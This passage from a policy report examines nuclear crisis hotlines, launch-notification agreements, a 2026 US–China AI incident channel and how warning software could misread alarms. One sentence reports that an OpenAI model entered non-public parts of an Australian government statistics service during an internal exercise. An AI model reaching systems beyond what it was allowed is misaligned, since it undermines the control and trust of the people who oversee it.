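The hotline's first serious test was the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Egypt was already claiming that American planes had joined the war. President Johnson sent a message telling the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed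 the message to Egypt's president.

On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel stopped. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text to make sure that "military" was the right word. Johnson answered that he was pressing Israel for a ceasefire. He also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, knowing that Soviet ships would notice. Thompson recalled that, at the start of the week, American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier and had been told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message opened that way, and officials in Moscow wondered whether the president was mocking them.

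The hotline was less useful in the next Arab–Israeli war. On 23 October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon used it to accuse each other's allies of breaking a ceasefire. The next night, the most dangerous message came by telephone instead, when the Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev threatened to act alone if the United States would not join him in enforcing the ceasefire. The Nixon administration put American forces around the world on higher alert and let Soviet intelligence discover the alert.

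### The Accidents Measures Agreement, article by article

Leaders choose what to send over a hotline. On 30 September 1971, the day they agreed on the satellite circuits, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed what is known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, which requires each of them to send certain messages to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

| Article | What it requires | Bearing on AI in early warning |
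|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each side maintains and improves its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, as it thinks necessary | Could include software safeguards, but each side judges its own |
| 2 | Immediate notice of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war; the owner tries to disarm or destroy the weapon | Applies whatever the cause, including a software error |
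| 3 | Immediate notice when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with them or their communications, if this could lead to war | Fits spoofing and cyberattack; fits an internal fault badly |
| 4 | Advance notice of missile launches that go beyond national territory towards the other side | Fewer ambiguous objects for a program to classify |
| 5 | In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side acts so as to avoid misinterpretation, and may give or request information | The natural place for a software fault, but telling is optional |
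| 6 | Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline | Requires no new equipment |
| 7 | The sides consult on implementation and possible amendments | Could extend the agreement to software |
| 8 and 9 | Unlimited duration; in force from signature | No renewal needed |

Article 3 is the most relevant to false warnings. It requires the side that detects something unusual to report it, even though the other side is more likely to know what it is. In late 1975, intense infrared light dazzled American warning satellites over the Soviet Union, and some officials feared a laser attack. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines, which Soviet officials could have explained the same day.

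The duty to notify under Article 3 is limited because each government decides for itself whether an event "could create a risk" of war. Staff who dismiss an alarm within eight minutes can reasonably conclude that it created no such risk. The United States is not known to have sent such a notice after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Those two alarms also fall outside the wording, because they began in the American computers and not with an unidentified object or outside interference. A program that fuses sensor data and wrongly reports an attack would be the same kind of event, and Article 5 would allow the operators' government to disclose the error but not require it to. Adding "malfunction of warning software" to Article 3 would cover such events, but it would also oblige each government to report its own failures, which the 1971 negotiators largely avoided requiring.

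### Lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have never had an agreement of this kind, but they do have telephone lines. A link between the two presidents opened in 1998, and one between the defence ministries in 2008. A 2015 arrangement set out how the ministries should use theirs to notify each other of a military crisis. But to use the defence link, one side must ask for a call, and the other decides whether and when to take it.

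China has often declined to respond quickly to American calls in a crisis. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese base with 24 people aboard. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not respond to the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, for around twelve hours. China released the crew after eleven days, once Prueher delivered a letter of regret.

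In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the few times Washington had used its hotline to Beijing, it rang for hours in an empty room. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to restore the suspended channels only in November 2023.

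One reason China leaves crisis calls unanswered is that a duty officer cannot easily speak for the country before the top leadership has settled on a position, which takes time. Beijing also withholds contact to signal displeasure. Some Chinese strategists object to crisis lines themselves, arguing that a reliable one would make American ships and aircraft more willing to operate close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a bad driver. American officials answer that the flights will continue in any case. Both arguments may be right about routine patrols, but they have little to do with a missile warning, when an unanswered call could make the alarm look real.

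### What hotlines have and have not done

No one can observe how a crisis would have gone without the hotline, so the case for it rests on particular messages. The strongest example is the *Liberty* message, in which Johnson explained a move that Moscow might otherwise have read as American entry into the war. The broader claim that the hotline ended the 1967 crisis is harder to support, because Israel stopped after taking the Golan Heights, both superpowers already wanted a ceasefire, and the United States was also sending signals through the Sixth Fleet.

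In the clearest recent success, direct calls addressed a false belief about an attack. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared the United States was about to strike. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that no attack was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the Capitol. Milley later told the Senate that the calls were meant to reduce tension. In the Bayes calculation, he was trying to lower the Chinese prior. The Chinese side answered this time, but only people in Beijing know whether he succeeded.

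Lines between officers have been used more than lines between leaders. From 2015, American and Russian air commanders in Syria spoke daily to keep their aircraft apart. In February 2018, when a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American position there, US officers asked over the line whether the troops were Russian. Russian officers denied it, and the Americans bombed the column. The line probably helped keep the two governments from fighting each other, though it did not save the men on the ground. The two militaries set up a similar line after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and had reportedly put it to real use once by that November.

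Hotlines seem to help officials who already want restraint to explain a particular action. They do little when one side is trying to frighten the other, as in 1973. More important for early warning, there is no published case of a message between governments correcting a false missile warning during the alarm. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, the people watching the sensors corrected the warnings themselves. One reason is that messages can take too long. During the worst exchange of June 1967, Johnson's answer to Kosygin took most of an hour, longer than a missile takes to cross the Arctic.

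### The cyber arrangement of 2013

The nearest precedent for notices about software is an agreement that Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced in June 2013. Under it, the two countries' computer emergency teams would swap technical data on malicious software that appeared to come from the other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, already staffed around the clock, would pass on formal questions about incidents "of national concern". A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The governments saved time by using offices that were already in contact.

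The best-known use of the cyber channel came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. Russian hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic Party, and Obama had already confronted Putin in person. According to the *Washington Post* and NBC News, the White House used the channel to warn Moscow that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to conduct in cyberspace. The Russian reply was reportedly noncommittal. American officials saw no large attack on voting systems on election day, but there is no way to tell whether the warning played a part, and the stolen emails were already public. In 2022 a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel after the invasion of Ukraine.

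The arrangement shows how quickly a technical line can come to be used for accusations. In 2016 the sender was alleging an attack, which the receiver had strong reason to deny. A government reporting a malfunction in its own AI system would instead be admitting something embarrassing. That gives the message some credibility, but it also gives the government a strong reason not to send it.

### The AI incident channel

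Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates their outcomes as "modest". This was partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the channel did not survive the change of administration. The next round came more than two years later, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given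 the growing number of incidents with advanced systems.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, with both countries' trade negotiators present, and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing wanted to reopen the issue, and that Bessent presented the idea as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty. China gave no answer at the time. Six days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the AI incident channel.

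The American and Chinese announcements use different terms for AI, which could affect which incidents the channel covers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with a further exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's Foreign Ministry and state media kept the term "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The two versions match if "super intelligence" simply means AI. But if an official in Washington took the term literally, the American version would not cover an incident involving a modest program that sorts radar returns, while the Chinese version would.

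Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what the notices would contain. By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff it or what the receiver should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They have not published a response time either.

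Chinese commentators noticed the gaps too. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that the details would wait for November. It calls for the two sides to settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The last demand goes beyond anything in the 1971 agreement and is hard to reconcile with the American position. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

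Bessent leads for the United States, and China's commerce ministry places the September talks under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This arrangement has an advantage over the one in 2024 because Bessent and He deal directly with their presidents and meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could also interrupt the AI talks, and finance and trade officials do not run missile-warning centres.

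The largest open question for early warning is whether military systems count. Officials seem to have civilian examples in mind. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each side's models, and the Yuyuan Tantian article concerns models that escape control. EconoTimes mentions a case of this sort from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. But Bessent used the same term, SI, when describing the leaders' November understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions, so the term does not exclude weapons.

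China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. A fault in a warning system would be at least as suited to that memorandum as to the AI channel, so each office could assume that the other will handle it.

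### What happened in November

There is no public sign that a separate session of the dialogue took place in November. In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, which he said was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

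Bessent reported only one concrete result, the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. In the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentioned no staff, threshold or opening date for the incident channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the next round as due that month. Washington may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, and officials may have met without announcing it. Either way, the details that the Chinese negotiators had put off until November were still not public by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

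### A suspected software fault, minute by minute

A Chinese expert whose views are summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one side could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has the same concern about cyber incidents that involve AI. In early warning, a government could also mistake an error by its own system for an attack.

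In this invented case, the United States and China are in a crisis over Taiwan and both have raised their military readiness. A Chinese program that merges satellite and radar data reports, with 94 per cent confidence, that a submarine in the Pacific has launched five missiles, which will hit in about thirteen minutes. Within two minutes, officers check the satellite and radar data separately. The satellite shows one faint flash and the radar shows nothing yet. Engineers updated the program four days earlier, and the officers suspect a fault. But the alarm has already put several missile brigades on higher alert, and American satellites can see some of the movement.

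A useful Chinese message could be four sentences long: "Our warning system reported five missiles from this area at this time. We think the report is an error. Some of our units have raised their readiness as a precaution, but no one has ordered a launch. Have you launched anything?" The American reply could be as short: "We have not launched any missiles from land, sea or air in the past hour. We are not holding an exercise in that area. We see your units moving and will not raise our own readiness for the next thirty minutes."

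Each side would have reasons to doubt the other. The Americans would notice that a government preparing to strike first might send the same message to explain why its launchers were moving. Even if they believed it, they would worry that China's warning system had reported a nonexistent attack during a crisis. They might also wonder whether the message was genuine or a test of how they would react. The Chinese would know that an attacker would deny the attack. They might also suspect that American sabotage caused the fault, since ten minutes is too short to tell a bad update from a cyberattack.

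Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the reply should change the officers' estimate of the chance of a real attack. In this example, they start at 49 per cent, the figure for two sensors with a small shared fault in the earlier illustration. The example assumes that Washington would get a denial through within ten minutes 90 per cent of the time if it were not attacking, and 60 per cent of the time if it were. The second figure is lower because an attacking government would want to lie but might be keeping the secret from the people who answer the line. The example also assumes that the radar would detect a real attack 99 times out of 100 once the missiles had risen above its horizon.

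| What the Chinese officers learn | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 49% |
| Washington sends a prompt denial | 39% |
| Washington does not answer in ten minutes | 79% |
| The separate radar feed stays empty after missiles should have appeared | about 1% |

A denial reassures the officers a little. Their own radar reassures them far more, provided that the fusion program has not altered the feed. Silence does more harm than a denial does good, because the officers expect an innocent government to answer. The exact percentages depend on guesses, but the direction of these effects does not, as long as an innocent government is more likely than a guilty one to reply in time. An unanswered call is worse on a line that people expect to work than on the old defence link, where the caller can infer very little from silence.

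The percentages leave out that the American reply could still persuade the officers to wait three more minutes, by which time radar will show whether the warning is real. The promise about readiness is also stronger evidence than the denial, because Chinese satellites and listening posts can check part of it, though perhaps not within ten minutes.

Even this would require the two governments to prepare in advance. Officers on duty would need authority to send a first notice without waiting for the leadership, which would be a large change for China and a substantial one for the United States. Translators cannot work from scratch at that speed, so the message would have to be a form with blanks for the time, the place, the state of readiness and the question asked. The form should leave out raw sensor data and the name of the program, or neither military would agree to fill it in. Both sides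 would also have to send the form for minor faults in quiet months, so that an officer who receives a notice about five missiles has earlier notices to compare it with.

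## Advance notice of missile launches and exercises

Announcing a missile test in advance lets a government explain the launch before a rival's satellites detect it. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to do this only for missiles that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. Later agreements covered more launches, standardized the messages and set up a permanent office in each country to exchange them.

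### The path of one notice

The US–Soviet *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* of May 1988, which the U.S. State Department publishes in full, requires the United States to tell Russia at least 24 hours before it test-fires a missile such as the unarmed Minuteman III, which usually flies from Vandenberg in California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. A watch officer at the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center sends the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warhead will land to the matching centre in Russia's Defence Ministry. The notice is valid for four days from the planned date, and the United States need not send another if it cancels the test or postpones it within those days.

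For a launch from a submarine, the sender names only a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, which conceals the submarine's exact position. The sender also decides how large to draw the impact area. The agreement does not require the sender to state the type or number of missiles, or the receiving government to pass the notice on to its radar crews.

Members of Congress first proposed the risk reduction centres in 1982. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), Americans worried about escalation through a misreading or a third country's actions, while the Soviet leadership worried more about a direct clash with a stronger United States. A congressional working group wanted "crisis control centres", but the 1987 agreement created offices with the narrower job of passing on notices that other agreements required.

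*Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that the Washington centre received more than 1,000 Russian messages a year until March 2023, nearly all of them under New START. Satellites and undersea cables link the centres. On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the Pentagon had cut the normal military links, American officials used the centre to tell Moscow that US forces had gone on higher alert and that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

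Under a separate 1989 agreement, each side gives at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year. The obligation is small, but *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found that the two governments have regularly used the agreement to announce significant exercises.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII climbed above 1,400 kilometres, much higher than earlier rockets from that site, and came down in the Arctic near Svalbard. Norway's Foreign Ministry had written to neighbouring governments, including Russia's, about the launch the previous month. The letter reached Moscow, but nobody passed it on to the crew of the Olenegorsk radar near Murmansk.

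The crew saw a fast object with several stages rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might operate. Petrov had doubted that a war would begin with only five missiles, but Russian planners feared that an attack could open with a single one, either aimed at a command post or exploding high above Russia to blind its radars.

*Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) repeats the most alarming account, in which the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes and he activated his nuclear briefcase and ordered the missile forces to prepare to launch. In this account, the military established that the rocket was harmless only after he gave the order. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, later described the episode as the most dangerous moment of the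 nuclear missile age.

Others think the danger was much smaller. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, argued in 1997 that the warning and command system had worked as its designers intended. Opening the briefcase connects the president to his commanders and is an early step in the procedure, well short of a decision to fire. Geoffrey Forden, an American specialist on missile warning, pointed out that Russia's satellites showed no launches from American silos. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has also doubted that the incident was as dramatic as some accounts claim. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to present himself as in command.

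The sceptics are probably right that Russia was not close to launching. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and by most accounts officers worked out within about eight minutes that the rocket was flying away from Russia. But both sides accept that Norway gave notice weeks ahead and that the people at the radar had not received it. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because Norway was not a party to it and the rocket was not a weapon.

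### Wider agreements

After the scare, Washington and Moscow tried to cover more launches. A memorandum of December 2000 would have added space launches and missiles that fly only about 500 kilometres. It also called for a second notice within 48 hours after each launch. Neither government put the memorandum into effect, because they quarrelled over funding and liability, and Russia refused while the United States pursued missile defences in Europe. (The same disputes stalled their plan for a joint warning centre.)

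The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment from 2002, asks its members to notify one another of ballistic missile and space launches. A notice gives the general class of the rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. About 145 states have joined, but China, North Korea, Pakistan and Iran have not. Even the major powers have complied inconsistently. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not doing the same. The United States agreed to start in 2010, for most of its strategic missile launches and for civilian space launches, The Moscow Times reported in *US agrees to announce missile launches*.

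China does have a formal agreement with Russia on advance notice of launches, signed in 2009 and extended in 2020 to 16 December 2030. Chinese missile tests usually fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory, and Russia had pressed for years to be notified of them. The agreement covers space launches, as well as missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres that fly in listed directions, broadly towards the other country. Each side may keep secret two missile launches a year that the agreement would otherwise cover.

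| Agreement | What it covers | When notice is due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | Land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km and submarine missiles above 600 km | At least 24 hours ahead | In force |
| US–Soviet, 1989 | One major heavy-bomber exercise a year | At least 14 days ahead | In force |
| US–Russian memorandum, 2000 | Shorter-range missiles and space launches as well | 24 hours to 30 days ahead, and again after launch | Never implemented |
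| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space launches | Before launch, with no minimum interval | 145 states, without China |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Missiles above 2,000 km in listed directions, and space launches | 24 hours to 30 days ahead, and again after launch | Extended to December 2030 |

None of these agreements specifically covers cruise missiles or glide vehicles. A 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan doesn't specifically cover cruise missiles either. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident 48 hours later at a press conference.

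### After New START

Most of the notices required by New START had stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and that June the United States stopped reporting its missile and launcher locations and withheld flight data from its missile tests, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). American officials expected Russian messages to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 number.

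The launch notices survived because the 1988 agreement does not depend on any other treaty. It has no expiry date, and either government must give 12 months' written notice to withdraw. Russia promised in 2023 to keep sending the notices. In November 2024 it notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, about thirty minutes ahead according to the Kremlin. The Oreshnik's range appears to fall below the agreement's threshold, so Russia seems to have gone beyond its obligations by using the channel to give notice of a real attack on a third country.

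In June 2026 Russia's Foreign Ministry said that the hotlines with Washington still worked and that both sides were still observing several formal arrangements, according to the Moscow broadcaster Moskva 24 (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, also describes Russian officials as committed to launch notices. The governments do not publish the notices, and Alberque and colleagues infer continued compliance partly from the absence of accusations. This is reasonable evidence because the two governments have accused each other of breaking most of their other agreements.

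The loss of the New START messages affects early warning less directly. Each side used them to report which of its missiles and bombers had moved or changed status, and analysts learned from them what normal activity looked like. Without them, analysts will find it harder to tell when unusual activity in a crisis is harmless.

### China's tests over the Pacific

No agreement requires China and the United States to notify each other of missile launches. On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. China said it had told "relevant countries", reportedly the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had informed it.

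China carried out another test on 6 July 2026, when a submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The navy again said it had notified relevant countries (Xinhua, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, 2026). A defence ministry spokesperson called the notice a sign of openness and transparency (Xinhua, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026). The US State Department said the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026).

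These accounts are compatible, because China has promised a particular notice period and set of details to Russia but never to the United States. A few hours' notice can be enough for a warning centre if it goes straight to the duty officers, whereas several weeks' notice was not enough in 1995. But short notice leaves little time to ask about a missing impact area, and a government that gives notice only when it chooses can stop doing so in a crisis.

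On 11 August 2026, the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. They criticised recent testing in the Pacific without naming China (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). Russia's Foreign Ministry called the proposal unrealistic and muddled, according to Lenta.ru (2026), and said that Russia did not consider it addressed to them, according to Vedomosti (2026). The objection is odd if it concerns the 24-hour notice period, because Russia has accepted that period in its agreements with both Washington and Beijing.

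### Checking a notice

Launch notices need no inspectors, because the receiving government can compare them with what its own satellites and radars detect. A government that announces a test and fires somewhere else, or launches without notice, will be found out within minutes. Acton and colleagues argue that this makes a separate verification system unnecessary, and that the notices are useful precisely because the receiving states can detect the launches.

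Checking a launch against its advance notice has limits. Sensors cannot tell a dummy warhead from a real one, so a test is recognisable mainly because the missile is heading for empty ocean. This is harder to judge for a glide vehicle, whose target is hard to predict. Small Pacific states have no warning satellites and must rely on what others tell them. Confirmation also comes only after the launch, when leaders may already be on a conference call.

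No such check exists for a notice that a government has changed its warning software.

### Notices as data for warning software

The simplest use of software here needs no machine learning. A program could show every notice on the radar crew's screen, draw the announced launch and impact areas, and alert the crew when a detected missile matches a notice. This would address the failure of 1995, if the office receiving the notice entered it into the program.

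Notices sent after a launch could also give developers confirmed examples of a rival's tests. Alberque and colleagues suggest using AI to collect the public hazard warnings that governments issue to pilots and sailors, match them with known launches and predict future ones. Governments can use these warnings to close an area without giving a reason. China issues them regularly, so such a program could show that Beijing already gives a form of launch notice. The American centre has also experimented with machine translation, in case it has to handle more languages than it can staff around the clock. A mistranslated coordinate would have large consequences, so numbers should be sent in fixed fields that need no translation.

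A rival also has some control over the input to a warning program that relies on notices. Suppose, for illustration, that in a severe crisis one in 100 of a rival's missile launches would be an attack, that the rival announces 95 per cent of its tests, and that it would send a false notice for one attack in ten. Out of 10,000 launches, the figures would be as follows.

| What the warning centre has | Tests | Attacks | Chance of an attack |
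|---|---|---|---|
| A launch, before anyone checks for a notice | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| A launch with a notice | 9,405 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| A launch without a notice | 495 | 90 | about 15% |

A program trained on these records would learn to treat announced launches as nearly harmless, which would help an attacker. It would also treat a missing notice as a serious sign, especially if the rival usually announced its tests. If the rival announced 99 per cent of them, the chance of attack after an unannounced launch would rise to about 48 per cent. A clerk who forgot to forward a notice could then cause a worse alarm than if the two countries had never exchanged notices.

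The danger would be greatest if the software ignored launches from an announced area. Under the 1988 rules, a notice of a submarine test can cover a quarter of an ocean for four days, and the sender need not say how many missiles the submarine will fire. A safer program would still detect every missile and compare its launch time, launch area and predicted impact point with the notice. If a missile left the announced path, or if more missiles appeared than the sender had announced, the program would stop treating the notice as evidence that the launch was harmless. Operators should see the sensor result before the notice, for the same reason they should see satellite and radar results separately.

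Forgery is less of a concern on the dedicated line between the two risk reduction centres than with public hazard warnings, which many offices issue over open networks. A program that reads both should give more weight to messages from the dedicated line.

### A three-way agreement

In the most detailed proposal, by Acton and colleagues, China, Russia and the United States would announce all space launches, and all tests of ballistic missiles and glide vehicles above set thresholds, generally a range of 500 kilometres. The three countries would give notice at least 24 hours before a launch window of up to seven days, including the number of missiles, and send a second message within 48 hours of the launch. Most of these terms come from the agreements of 1988, 2000 and 2009. The proposal adds glide vehicles and a line on which Beijing and Washington could exchange the messages.

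China's main objection is probably that American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch. The proposal's answer is that warning satellites watch all the time and that safety warnings already precede tests over the ocean. This is convincing for tests over the Pacific but less so for tests inside China, where an adversary could use a notice to decide which site to photograph and when to have listening equipment ready. China also tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined, and it may not want to draw attention to the number.

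China has more to gain from advance notice of American missile launches now that it is preparing to adopt a launch-on-warning posture, because mistaking a test for an attack would be far more dangerous.

Alberque and colleagues judge that Russia would almost certainly reject a three-way agreement, because it wants Britain and France included in any nuclear talks that go beyond two countries. Washington has also proposed notices among all five recognised nuclear powers, and France, Britain and the United States called for a launch notice mechanism in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*. The five have not agreed on it. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). That makes a three-way format look less unlikely than it did in May, but the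 presidents set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Russia already has launch notification agreements with both the United States and China, so the largest gap would close if those two countries adopted the text of the 1988 U.S.-Soviet agreement between themselves. That text has six short articles, and China has accepted most of the same terms in its agreement with Russia.

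### Notice of exercises that software directs

A government could also announce exercises in which AI directs aircraft, ships or missile units. The aim would be to keep a rival's analysts or warning software from mistaking fast or unusually coordinated movements for preparations to attack. The United States and China could give such notices under a 2014 memorandum on major military activities, which is voluntary and does not require notice of any particular exercise.

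Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other nuclear measures, because governments are already discussing the risks of AI. That may help to start talks, but a notice of an AI exercise would raise the same Chinese concern about secrecy as a launch notice. It would also be much harder to verify, because satellites can count the aircraft in an exercise but cannot show whether a person or a program is directing them. The governments would first have to agree on how much automation makes an exercise an AI exercise.

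A notice that describes what the units will do would be more useful. For example, it could read, "Up to forty unmanned aircraft will fly in this area on Tuesday and may turn together towards the coast." A radar crew could compare this with its screen, whether people or software control the aircraft. The sender would not have to reveal anything about its software, and the receiver could check the claim on the day.

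## Shared early-warning data

Sharing early-warning data is more ambitious than giving notice of planned launches. It would let officers see what the other side's satellites and radars are detecting while they try to decide whether an alarm is real. The United States and Russia have done this once, for a little over two weeks, and the data flowed almost entirely one way.

### Side by side in Colorado

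In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Moscow to share information on missile launches through a permanent centre in Russia. The centre could not open before the end of 1999, and engineers feared that programs storing the year as two digits would then misread the year 2000. Specialists did not expect this "Y2K" bug to launch a missile, but it might make a warning system falsely report an attack, especially in Russia. Russia accepted an American proposal for a temporary centre in Colorado Springs (Garamone 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*). It withdrew in spring 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia, and returned in September (Scoblic, *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia*).

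The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability was at Peterson Air Force Base, near NORAD's command post under Cheyenne Mountain. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes shifts of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. Crews worked around the clock from 30 December, with a secure telephone line to Moscow. NORAD supplied the data, which came mainly from long-range radars and heat-sensing satellites, according to The Washington Times (1999).

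For each launch of a missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres, the screens were to show the time and place of launch, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. Russia contributed no electronic data, though its officers could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts suspected that Moscow wanted to hide how far its network had decayed.

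On 31 December Russian forces fired three Scud missiles at Chechnya. American warning satellites, which the Pentagon had upgraded since the 1991 Gulf War to detect short-range missiles, detected the launches, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999). The Scuds flew less than 500 kilometres, so the launches were outside the centre's remit. No false alarm occurred, and the crews never had to settle a disputed warning. Officers from the two sides could evidently work in the same room and watch the same screen. But Russia had walked out nine months earlier over a crisis in Europe, and such a centre would be most useful during a crisis.

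### The plan for Moscow

Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for the permanent centre, the Joint Data Exchange Center, on 4 June 2000. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each country's warning system would detect a launch, process the data and send a short report to the centre in Moscow, in near real time "if possible". Two Americans and two Russians would be on duty there at all times. The full staff would be 16 Americans and 81 Russians, 50 of them guards.

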